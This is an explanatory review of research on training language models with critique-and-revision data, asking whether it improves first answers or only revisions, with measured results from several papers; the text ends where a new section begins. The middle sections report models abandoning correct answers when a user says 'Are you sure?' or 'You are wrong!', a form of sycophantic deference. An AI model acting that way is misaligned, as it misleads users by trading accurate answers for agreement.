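# Does training a model on critique and revision improve its first answers, or only its revisions?

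## What is a first attempt, and why train a model to revise at all?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it a piece at a time. Developers can train them to revise, using examples that each contain a question, a faulty answer, some sign of the fault, and a better answer. This training should make a model more useful when a user asks it to check its work. It may or may not also improve the model's first answer, the one it gives before anyone asks for a check. The two effects are easy to confuse because either one can improve the model's final answers.

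*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a Google DeepMind model's first attempt at a problem and its revision. The model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. On its first attempt, it replaced the three factors with 4, 6 and 8, multiplied them to get 192, and gave the remainder as 1. The correct remainder is 3, since 192 = 27 × 7 + 3. The model was then told that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. This time it reduced 8 to 1 before multiplying, got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and correctly answered 3. The same instruction follows every first answer, right or wrong, so it gave the model no information about whether this answer was wrong.

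This model had already been trained with SCoRe, the method that the paper introduces. If such training does teach a model to correct its mistakes, will the model now reduce the 8 straight away and answer 3 on a new problem of the same kind, or will it still answer 1 and reach 3 only when someone asks again? In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct one to begin with.

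### Terms

The first attempt, written y1, is the answer a model gives to the original question without seeing any earlier answer or feedback. Many current models write out long reasoning before they respond and may consider several candidate answers, all of which is part of the first attempt. Revision on request, written y2, is the second answer the model gives after it gets y1 back with an instruction to check or improve it. A critique, c, may come between the two. It is text about what is right or wrong in y1, written by a person, another model or the same model. Huang and colleagues call the procedure intrinsic self-correction when nothing from outside indicates whether y1 was right. The remainder problem is an example.

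Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce given text. To teach revision, developers use critique-and-revision pairs. Each contains a question, a first answer, a critique (or just a signal that the answer was wrong), and a corrected answer. Training makes the model more likely to produce the corrected answer when it is given the other three parts.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying supplied text. A procedure scores the answers (for mathematics, usually by comparing the final result with the known one), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Self-distillation shows a model some extra information and trains the same model to match the resulting output without seeing that information.

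All of these give the model more practice on the questions, and that practice may raise its scores on its own. To measure what revising adds, experimenters therefore need a single-turn control, a model trained on the same questions with one attempt each.

### What a higher second score can mean

First-attempt accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at y1, and second-attempt accuracy the share it answers correctly at y2. Papers often write them Acc@t1 and Acc@t2. The corrected share is the share of all questions that go from wrong to right between the two attempts, and the spoiled share is the share that go from right to wrong. Questions that stay right or stay wrong count the same both times, so

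second-attempt accuracy = first-attempt accuracy + corrected share − spoiled share.

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, before their own training, on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The model got 263 problems (52.6%) right on its first attempt. When it revised its answers, it corrected 23 wrong ones (4.6% of all problems) but spoiled 79 right ones (15.8%), which left 207 problems (41.4%) right.

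Suppose training raises second-attempt accuracy by ten points, to 51.4%. The gain could come from any of the three terms. The first row below is measured, and the other three are invented.

| | First attempt | Corrected | Spoiled | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Better first answers | 62.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 51.4 |
| More corrections | 52.6 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 51.4 |
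| Fewer spoiled answers | 52.6 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 51.4 |

The spoiled share can fall even if a model has no skill at finding mistakes. A model that copied out its first answer every time would correct nothing, yet it would score 52.6% at the second attempt, 11.2 points more than the untrained model. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case close to this. The open model OLMo-3-7B answered the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had 533 right answers before revision and the same 533 after it. The procedure included a checking step that kept the old answer unless the model called for a change, and it kept nearly all of them. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also changed little in total, going from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but it corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31.

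The two shares also depend on how good the first attempt was. Zhang therefore divides the spoiled answers by the number that were right to begin with, which gives a harm rate, and the corrected ones by the number that were wrong, which gives a recovery rate. The identity then becomes

change in accuracy = (1 − first-attempt accuracy) × recovery rate − first-attempt accuracy × harm rate.

When revising, untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and made 30% of its right ones wrong. Because about half its first answers were right, it needed roughly equal rates of correction and harm to break even. A model that is right 95% of the time needs a correction rate nineteen times its harm rate. So if training improves first answers but leaves both rates unchanged, the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second will get worse, and a reader who uses it to measure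 revising skill will wrongly conclude that the skill declined.

### What prompting alone achieved

Results from early 2023 suggested that simply asking a model to revise might be enough, which would make training unnecessary. *Self-Refine* (2023) described a loop in which one model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and rewrites it, using three prompts and no training. *Reflexion* (2023) turned a success or failure signal from the task into a written reflection, which it added to the model's input for the next try. It reported gains of 20% on a question-answering test and up to 11% on Python programming.

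When Huang and colleagues removed the outside help, accuracy mostly fell. After one round of review, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 75.1% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K, and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 43.5%. All three wordings of the review request that they tried on GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score.

The earlier successes had two other sources. One was that Reflexion and similar experiments used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so right answers were never revised. Revision therefore couldn't spoil a right answer, and accuracy could only rise or stay the same. When Huang and colleagues used the same method, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%, whereas revising without it had halved the score.

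In Self-Refine, an unclear first prompt weakened the first attempts on at least one task. The model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear. The feedback stage supplied that requirement, and Self-Refine reported that coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first attempt alone reached 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%. In training experiments, too, apparent skill at revising may come from information that the first prompt lacked.

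Huang and colleagues attributed the failures to the models' inability to tell whether their own reasoning was right. They made an exception for inappropriate responses, which a model can often recognise even when it cannot find an error in a derivation. A survey the following year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model produced successful self-correction on general tasks. It did find that self-correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, and after large-scale fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result is much of the case for training models to revise.

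### Finding the error and fixing it

Poor judgement is not the whole problem, because models can fail to correct their answers even when given a good critique. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use feedback under nearly ideal conditions. A second model received the correct answer, along with a worked solution where one existed, and wrote feedback that did not give the answer away. The models under test, including Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning, had up to ten tries. They improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by making full use of the feedback. Of the problems that the two Claude 3.7 versions never solved, between 62.8% and 100%, depending on the test, were cases where the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to apply it. The 100% figures should carry less weight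 because two of the three come from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. Neither the model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the subject predicted which errors would persist.

Models show a related weakness in open-ended work. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have one right answer and a tempting wrong one. When an item broke the rules, for instance by copying a published question, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. But about 85% of the unsuccessful retries failed in the same way as the original item, which suggests that many of the successes came by chance. The rise is also a generous estimate of the benefit of revision, because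 only failed items were retried, so revision again had no chance to spoil a valid one.

Newer models repair errors much more often, at least when the errors are not their own. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted faults in good answers, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the faults when only asked to improve the answer and 95.6% when given feedback. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% and 77.9%. The planted faults were in otherwise sound answers from a strong model, whereas a model's own mistake may reflect a lack of knowledge, so these rates probably overstate how often the same models would fix errors in their own y1 answers.

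Answer format also matters. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, asked six models the same questions as free text and as multiple choice, with up to five rounds of revision. Free-text answers improved in the first round or two, but after that the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers hardly changed, so the models lost few right answers and corrected few wrong ones. That stability is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, which is also a multiple-choice test. The models and prompts differed, and format alone clearly does not determine whether revision helps or hurts.

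### Current models

More recent work shows that prompting a model to revise can improve its answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without outside feedback and found that, taken together, they improved on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these problems rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. It corrected its answers to 17.9% of them and didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Across the BBEH tasks, revision tended to help more when answers were easier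 to verify.

Zhang's wider survey of 29 open models is less favourable. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions. An unhelpful first prompt may explain part of one of the largest gains, as it did with Self-Refine. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but 17.4% is a very low start on problems where GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in 2023.

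How the request is worded can swamp everything else. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to several models and followed each answer, in separate runs, with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The counts for three of the models:

| Model | Follow-up | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Are you sure? | 169 | 7 | 2 | 174 |
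| Gemini 3 Pro | You are wrong! | 169 | 11 | 14 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Are you sure? | 131 | 10 | 9 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | You are wrong! | 131 | 11 | 93 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | Are you sure? | 133 | 6 | 72 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | You are wrong! | 133 | 11 | 30 | 114 |

The corrected column barely changes from row to row. Nearly all the variation is in the spoiled answers, and the wording that spoils them differs between Claude and GPT-5.2. Much of the failure comes from deferring to a user who expresses doubt, which has little to do with mathematical ability.

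*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) examines what models write when a user pushes back. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculation in 15% of replies when the user only asked for the answer again, and in 70 to 91% under most of the politely worded challenges. Those recalculated replies ended with the correct answer 85 to 94% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating, and when the user voiced the opposite opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Both models ran with extended reasoning off or minimal, so the contrast may be smaller in ordinary use.

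Training could make revision more reliable, so that it repairs errors on many kinds of task and leaves right answers alone however the user phrases the request. Revision would still require a second round of computation, which could be used in other ways. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over the same number of answers. With nine answers each, the vote scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%. A better first answer needs no second round, and it also helps users who never ask for a check.

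### Three possible outcomes of training

Training on critique and revision might improve revision only. First-attempt accuracy would stay where it was, at 52.6% in the Gemini example, while the model corrected more of its wrong answers or spoiled fewer of its right ones. Someone who asks a question once and acts on the reply would gain nothing. The same could happen with conduct, measured by the share of acceptable responses instead of accuracy. A model might still give a harmful or dishonest reply at first and correct it only when asked.

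Training on critique and revision might improve only first attempts. First-answer and second-answer accuracy would then rise together, the second answer would mostly repeat the first, and revision would correct or spoil almost no answers. A single-turn control, trained only to answer once, might have done as well with less effort.

Training might also improve both first answers and revisions. First-attempt accuracy would rise, and the model would correct a larger fraction of the remaining errors or change a smaller fraction of its right answers to wrong ones. The share of all answers that revision corrects could still shrink, because fewer first answers would be wrong.

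## Why might practice at revising change the first answer?

A critique-and-revision pair contains several pieces of text, and a developer can train the model to write each piece or only to read it. The same pair can therefore teach different things, some of which don't involve answering a user's question in a single reply.

### Four ways to train on one pair

Suppose the question x is "What is 17 × 6?" and the rest of the pair reads:

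- y1: "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 48, so the answer is 108."
- c: "7 × 6 is 42, not 48."
- y2: "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so the answer is 102."

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the loss. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the text y after reading x. The loss on y is −log π(y | x), which is zero if the model is certain to write y and grows as y becomes less likely. Developers can place the loss on different parts of the pair:

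- (a) −log π(y2 | x, y1, c). The model reads the question, the answer 108 and the critique, and learns to write the solution that ends in 102.
- (b) −log π(y2 | x). The model reads only the question and learns to write that same solution.
- (c) −log π(y1, c, y2 | x). The model reads only the question and learns to write everything else in order: the wrong answer, the critique and the correct solution.
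- (d) −log π(c | x, y1). The model reads the question and the answer 108, and learns to write "7 × 6 is 42, not 48."

Published methods use all four. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses critiques written by GPT-4o, is a standard example of (d). *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of (b). The model revises its answer using feedback, then is trained to produce that revision from the question alone. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) combines (a) and (c), but replaces the full critique with a short statement that the answer is wrong.

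Because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, the loss in (c) splits into three:

−log π(y1, c, y2 | x) = −log π(y1 | x) − log π(c | x, y1) − log π(y2 | x, y1, c).

The last two terms are (d) and (a). Only the first term depends on the question alone, and it teaches the model to write 108. So (b) and (c) both train directly on what follows the bare question, but (b) teaches the model to begin with the right solution and (c) with the wrong one. A model trained with (c) may still reach 102, because it also learns to continue past its mistake within a single reply, all of which the user sees as the first attempt.

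### How (a) and (d) could reach the bare question at all

A program that worked as a lookup table, with a separate list of probabilities for every text it might have to continue, would show no transfer from revisions to first answers. Training it with (a) would change only the entries for the question followed by 108 and the critique, and training it with (d) would change only the entries for the question followed by 108. If someone then asked "What is 17 × 6?", the program would use an entry that neither kind of training had changed.

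A neural network uses one set of weights for every text. After a small training step of size η on (a), the log-probability of giving the right solution to the bare question changes by approximately

η ∇log π(y2 | x) · ∇log π(y2 | x, y1, c),

where each ∇ lists how strongly every weight affects that log-probability. In the lookup table, no weight matters to both, so the product is zero. In a network it is positive if the weights that help with revising also help with answering, and negative if they pull the other way. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees a gain.

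### Reasons to expect transfer

One reason is that first answers and revisions may draw on the same knowledge. The model wrote 108 because it used 48 as the value of 7 × 6. If the same weights produce that value in both cases, training that corrects it in revisions will also correct it in first answers.

In this case, though, (a) may not teach much, because the critique already contains the number 42. The model can copy it, and once it copies reliably, the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change. Under (d), the model has to produce 42 itself. Writing critiques may therefore teach more arithmetic than revising in response to them, and a critique that says only "that is wrong" may leave more to learn than a detailed correction does.

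Pairs also show the model typical errors. Ordinary training on right answers makes 42 more likely and every other number less likely, but it doesn't show the model that 48 is the tempting mistake or why it is wrong. Pairs can also show more ways of solving each question. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) takes this to an extreme, building training examples from many candidate solutions to a single problem, each with a critique by a stronger model. But a single-turn control could also include several correct solutions per question, so only the exposure to wrong solutions is specific to training on critiques.

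This matters only if solving and checking use the same internal features, and several experiments bear on that. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on program-generated word problems with error-free solutions. The models' most common mistake was to start computing a quantity before the values it depends on were known. The researchers fitted a probe, a very small add-on that reads the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). It predicted with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to compute. It also detected about 60% of the cases in which the model had just named the wrong quantity. The hidden states therefore already contained much of the information needed to detect an error, even though the models had never seen one in training.

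Existing language models also produce information useful for checking an answer while they solve a problem. *CLUE* (2025) uses the difference between the hidden states at the start and end of the reasoning to judge whether an answer is right. *HSRM* (2026) feeds the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step to a verifier with only 2 million parameters. But both methods leave the language model frozen, so they don't establish that learning to check would improve solving.

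In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to judge solutions improves first attempts. They used reinforcement learning to train three sizes of Qwen2.5 only to judge their own solutions, with a right-or-wrong verdict instead of a written critique, and compared them with models trained only to solve problems. On six mathematics tests, the smallest model's first-attempt accuracy averaged 21.7% after training to judge and 20.2% after training to solve. For the largest model, the figures were 38.4% and 38.9%. Training to solve did not reliably improve judging, changing the three models' accuracy at it by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points.

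This is the best evidence here that practice at one task can improve the other through the weights alone, but it may not be evidence of shared features for checking. The models could reason before giving a verdict, and an obvious way to judge an answer is to work the problem again. Training to judge would then include much practice at solving, while training to solve need not include any judging. This would also explain why the transfer ran mostly from judging to solving.

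### Reasons to doubt it

Models can also use different internal mechanisms to check answers than to solve problems. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined how four small models internally process sums such as 5 + 8. All four could compute the sums perfectly, but they mostly accepted worked solutions that gave 16 as the result and repeated it as the final answer. Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only about 12% of such cases correctly.

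This was because the models used components in their middle layers to check whether the two numbers matched, while the correct sum became available only in later layers. When the researchers copied the state from layer 22 back into layer 1, the same model's accuracy improved by around 81%. If training improves only this sort of surface comparison, it is not obvious how it would improve the sums. However, the experiment covers only single-digit addition in small models, and training on critiques might itself connect the check to the computed sum.

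Another difficulty is that a model may detect an error only after making it. Ye and colleagues suggest that their models recognised a wrong step only after naming the quantity, because the computation then concentrated on that quantity instead of all the candidates. If so, the signal that a step is wrong isn't available when the model chooses the step, and training it to respond better to that signal would improve its corrections but not its choices.

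The most general objection is that the model can recognize which task it is doing by whether a failed attempt is present. Every example in (a) contains an earlier answer and some sign that it was wrong. First attempts have neither, so the model can reduce its loss by learning what to do when both are present. Song and colleagues make this argument about reinforcement learning, where a model may become good at using feedback without becoming better when there is none. In their experiments, first attempts mostly scored about the same after two-attempt training as after single-turn training, for example 35.2% against 37.3% on a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves. But on another puzzle, Binary Matrix, the two-attempt model scored 95.0% and the single-turn model 12.5%, so models do not always learn the two tasks separately.

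What a model learns from fine-tuning can depend strongly on the prompts used in training. Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), fine-tuned models on text with an undesirable trait while the prompt asked for that trait. Without the instruction, the models showed the trait much less. The proposed explanation is that the instruction already brings the model's output close to the training text, so training does little to change its default behaviour. A detailed critique could have the same effect, since it supplies the correction that the model would otherwise have to learn.

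Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that when a model is trained with a fixed prompt, even an irrelevant one, what it learns can fail to carry over to conversations without that prompt. Training with many rewordings of the prompt reduced the effect. Many revision datasets use one stock sentence to ask for a correction, so a model trained on them may use the skill mainly when it sees that sentence.

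Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), define a ratio, k, that can express partial transfer. It is training's effect in a neutral context divided by its effect in the training context, and they expect it to lie between 0 and 1 in many settings. For revision training, k would be the gain in first answers divided by the gain in revisions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests what might determine k. In Qwen2.5 models, behaviour that had become tied to a training prompt returned most strongly under prompts that produced similar hidden states, and this similarity predicted the return better than similarity of wording did. The result is a correlation across two behaviours. If it holds for revision, transfer will depend on how similar the model's hidden states are when it sees the question alone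 and when it sees the question with a failed answer.

### Does learning to write the error do harm?

Placement (c) raises another concern because it rewards the model for writing 108. Developers can avoid this by masking the error, which keeps the text in the context but drops its terms from the loss. *Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024) does this for two reasons: training on false statements might encourage the model to make more of them, and the model is meant to learn to correct its errors, not to make errors on purpose first. If the mask covers all of y1, (c) becomes (d) plus (a). No loss term then applies to the start of the answer, so it can improve only through shared weights.

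Ye and colleagues ran the main test of whether masking matters. They inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. Models trained from scratch on error-free solutions averaged 91.8% accuracy across the test sets. When each step had a 20% chance of a preceding error, accuracy rose to 96.2% without masking and 96.3% with it. At a 50% error rate, accuracy was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it. All models trained on the same amount of text, so those trained on solutions with errors covered fewer problems.

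The models didn't pick up the habit of making mistakes, either. At the 20% error rate, they went back to correct a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Even in that data, the correct step is the most likely continuation at every point, so a model that favours likely continuations will usually write it. The gain of 4.4 points could still have come from corrections rather than better first steps, because a few corrections for every ten problems would be enough to account for it.

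Masking did matter when the researchers started from a model trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With the smallest matrices, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2% without masking and to 90.5% with it. Larger matrices closed most of the gap but barely improved on the original model. Training all the weights on the same kind of data reached 96.9% with or without masking, but doubled the total amount of training. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model that learns to solve problems needs almost no extra training to detect errors, whereas correcting them is a separate skill that requires large changes to the weights.

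These results probably don't justify unmasked training on every set of pairs. The errors in Ye and colleagues' data are short, and most of the steps around them are right. If every example in a dataset instead gives a complete wrong answer right after the question, a model that learns the data well will do the same.

### What each account predicts

If revision training works by adding shared knowledge, (a) and (d) should raise first-attempt accuracy, but a single-turn control should gain at least as much because it practises the same facts more directly. If it works by exposing the model to errors, first-attempt accuracy should be higher than the single-turn control's, mainly on questions likely to elicit the mistakes in the training data. If the failed attempt acts as a cue, (a) should improve revisions but leave first-attempt accuracy near its old level, with k close to zero. In that case,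 varying the wording of the revision request should increase k.

Placement (b) should improve first attempts whether or not the model gets better at revising. Under placement (c), first attempts should end in the right answer more often but also grow longer, because they now include revisions. The answers the model reaches before correcting itself may not improve.

He and colleagues made an early comparison by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on (a) alone, on (c) alone and on both. In their revision test, they told the model whether its first answer was right. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct first attempts, serves as a single-turn control.

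| Training | First attempts, eight tests | First attempts, AIME 2024 | Revisions, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| (a) only | 52.2 | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| (c) only | 56.4 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| (a) and (c) | 57.6 | 66.7 | 71.7 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 54.3 | 64.2 | not reported |

Training on (a) alone did improve the first attempt. On AIME, the first attempt gained 2.5 points and the revision gained 6.0, so k is about 0.4, though the estimate is imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. Across all eight tests the gain was 2.4 points, about half the 4.5 from rejection fine-tuning, which used more training examples. These results fit the shared-knowledge explanation better than the idea that seeing errors has a special benefit.

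Placement (c) did better than the single-turn control, though it is less clear how. After training on (a) and (c) together, the model's first attempts on AIME averaged 8,458 tokens (words or pieces of words), up from 3,708, and contained many more phrases such as "wait" and "let me start over". At least some of the improvement in its first answers came from the model revising them before the reply ended.

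## Does fine-tuning on worked corrections improve first attempts?

In He and colleagues' comparison, training a model to revise improved its first attempts about half as much as training it to answer. That result comes from one model and one way of writing the examples. Other groups have also fine-tuned models on worked corrections, using different sources for the wrong and right answers. Kumar and colleagues tried four versions of this with one model, as baselines for SCoRe, and measured both first and second attempts for each.

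### Four sets of corrections for one model

Kumar and colleagues collected data by asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer MATH problems and then revise its answers. For the first dataset, they followed STaR, a method that trains a model on its own successes. They kept only the cases in which the model had replaced a wrong answer with a right one, fine-tuned the model on those, and ran this procedure for three rounds. For the second dataset, Pair-SFT, they placed a right answer after a wrong answer to the same problem, as if it were a revision, so the data didn't depend on the model revising well. They trained on these pairs for one round.

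Every example in both datasets goes from wrong to right, so a model could learn to change its answer whatever it was. The researchers therefore made an extended version of each dataset by adding pairs in which both answers were right. The results on the 500 test problems, in per cent:

| Training data | First attempt | Corrected | Spoiled | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
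| STaR | 55.4 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 41.2 | −14.2 |
| STaR, extended | 53.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 54.0 | +0.4 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 54.2 | +1.8 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 55.0 | 0 |

First-attempt scores hardly changed. The largest gain, 2.8 points, is 14 problems out of 500, which could plausibly be chance. There is also no obvious pattern, since the right-to-right pairs went with a lower first-attempt score under STaR and a higher one under Pair-SFT. The comparison lacks a supervised single-turn control, so even a clear gain could have come from more practice on MATH problems.

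Second attempts changed much more. Three of the four models gained about 13 points, almost entirely because they changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. None of them corrected more than 5.4% of the problems, compared with 4.6% before training. The model trained on plain STaR data changed 35% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 30% for the untrained model, as one would expect from training examples in which the first answer is always wrong.

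### Two ways the training failed

Kumar and colleagues measured how much the models changed their text between attempts by counting the edits needed to turn the first answer into the second and dividing by the combined length of the two. Untrained Gemini sometimes rewrote a large part of its answer. The fine-tuned models mostly made small changes and often none at all. Revision never changed whether the extended Pair-SFT model's answer was right. It had learned to always leave its answer alone, which is enough to remove the untrained model's 11-point loss.

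The other failure is that the Pair-SFT model corrected fewer of its own first attempts as training went on. The researchers also had it revise first attempts made by Gemini before fine-tuning, the same kind as the wrong answers in the dataset. It corrected more of these over time, though only slightly more on problems outside the training set. Fine-tuning changes the mistakes a model makes, so a fixed collection of old mistakes becomes less relevant as the model learns from it. The decline probably didn't happen because the model had fewer errors left to correct, since its first-attempt accuracy was almost the same as before.

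The same gap was wider in their programming experiment. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro with Pair-SFT on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Its success rate at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, rose from 47.3% to 59.8%. On HumanEval, where it had to write its own programs and then revise them, second-attempt accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.3%. First-attempt accuracy rose from 53.7% to 56.1%, but that is a gain of only four problems out of 164.

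The mismatch probably matters for first attempts as well. If corrections help by showing a model which mistakes to avoid, they should help most when it is still likely to make those mistakes.

### Correcting the model's latest attempts

One remedy is to keep collecting new mistakes. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RISE, in which the current model attempts each problem and the researchers follow the attempt with a better answer, either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 tries by the model itself. Between attempts, a stock sentence tells the model that its answer was wrong and asks for a correction. The researchers fine-tune the model on the results, giving more weight to better answers, and can then repeat the process with the new model.

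The paper's main claims are about improvement over five attempts. Llama-2-7B, for example, gained 17.7 points on GSM8K between its first answer and a majority vote over all five. The first-attempt scores, which the same tables contain, vary much more from model to model:

| Model | Source of better answers | Test | Before | After RISE | Single-turn control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | stronger model | GSM8K | 10.5 | 37.3 | 27.4 |
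| Llama-2-7B | stronger model | MATH | 1.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Mistral-7B | stronger model | GSM8K | 33.7 | 35.3 | none |
| Mistral-7B | stronger model | MATH | 7.5 | 6.7 | none |
| Mistral-7B | itself | GSM8K | 33.7 | 36.8 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | itself | GSM8K | 45.3 | 65.6 | none |

Most of Llama-2's 26.8-point gain on GSM8K came before the first round of RISE. Qu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on multi-attempt examples from a stronger model, because models of this size often failed to follow the required style and instructions. That step raised first-attempt accuracy to 32.9%, and two rounds of RISE added another 4.4 points. Some of the early gain must come from the model learning how to lay out an answer.

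The single-turn control used the stronger model's answers from the RISE data, with one attempt per example. It scored almost ten points below RISE on GSM8K and matched it on MATH. The GSM8K gap is one of the larger reported advantages of multi-attempt data over ordinary answers, but it isn't clear that revising produced it. The training objective, as written in the paper, covers every attempt including the first, so it also trains the model to give an improved answer when it sees only the question. This mixes placement (b) with placement (a), as defined earlier. RISE also weighted its examples by quality, unlike the control.

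The most striking result in the table is that training with RISE added about 20 points to Llama-3-8B's first-attempt accuracy but only one point to its gain from trying again. Qu and colleagues credit RISE with an 8.2-point improvement for this model, but that figure is the trained model's gain over five attempts, from 65.6% to 73.8%, and leaves out the improvement in its first answers. The untrained model already gained 7.2 points over five attempts, from 45.3% to 52.5%. The right answers used in training came from the model's own samples, so any fine-tuning on its own correct solutions might have produced a large part of the 20-point gain. There was no control to test this.

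Reading only the gain over turns can mislead in the other direction too. The paper lists a 6.6-point gain for Mistral-7B trained on its own answers, but the scores it gives, 36.8% and 39.5%, differ by only 2.7 points. The untrained model gained 5.3 points.

### Training on the correction alone

*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) reports a purer test of placement (a). The loss covered only the correction text, so training did not act directly on the first answer. The experiments used two small models, Phi3-mini and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 500 training and 500 test questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions. In each round, the model answered, wrote corrections, and trained on the corrections that passed a filter. The strict filter accepted only corrections that turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the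 looser filter also accepted corrections of answers that were already right.

First answers improved anyway. In the best variant, Phi3-mini's first answers went from 29.4% to 39.2% and its corrections reached 39.4%, so revising added almost nothing. This looks like the second of the three outcomes set out at the start, where the first answer already includes the improvements that revision used to add. But among the four variants that took first answers from the latest version of Phi3-mini, the gains were 9.8, 5.8, 2.2 and 0 points, and the two largest came with the strict filter. Qwen started at 21.2% and rose to either 24.4% or 30.0%. The paper gives both figures for what appears to be the same setting.

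These numbers are probably too high. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report the best test score over all rounds of training, and each experiment is a single run. They also had no single-turn control. They suggest that scores rose because the models gained factual knowledge or learned to reason better before answering. Added knowledge seems unlikely to explain much of the gain, because corrections to 500 questions contain few of the facts needed to answer 500 different ones. The models may also have scored higher by naming more candidates, since the scoring rule counts an answer as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it.

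The result is still hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the cue argument, that a model applies what it learns only when it sees a failed attempt. The learning may have transferred partly because corrections and first answers had the same layout here, a few steps of reasoning followed by a final answer. A model that learned to write better in that layout could do so in both.

### Adding corrections to ordinary solutions

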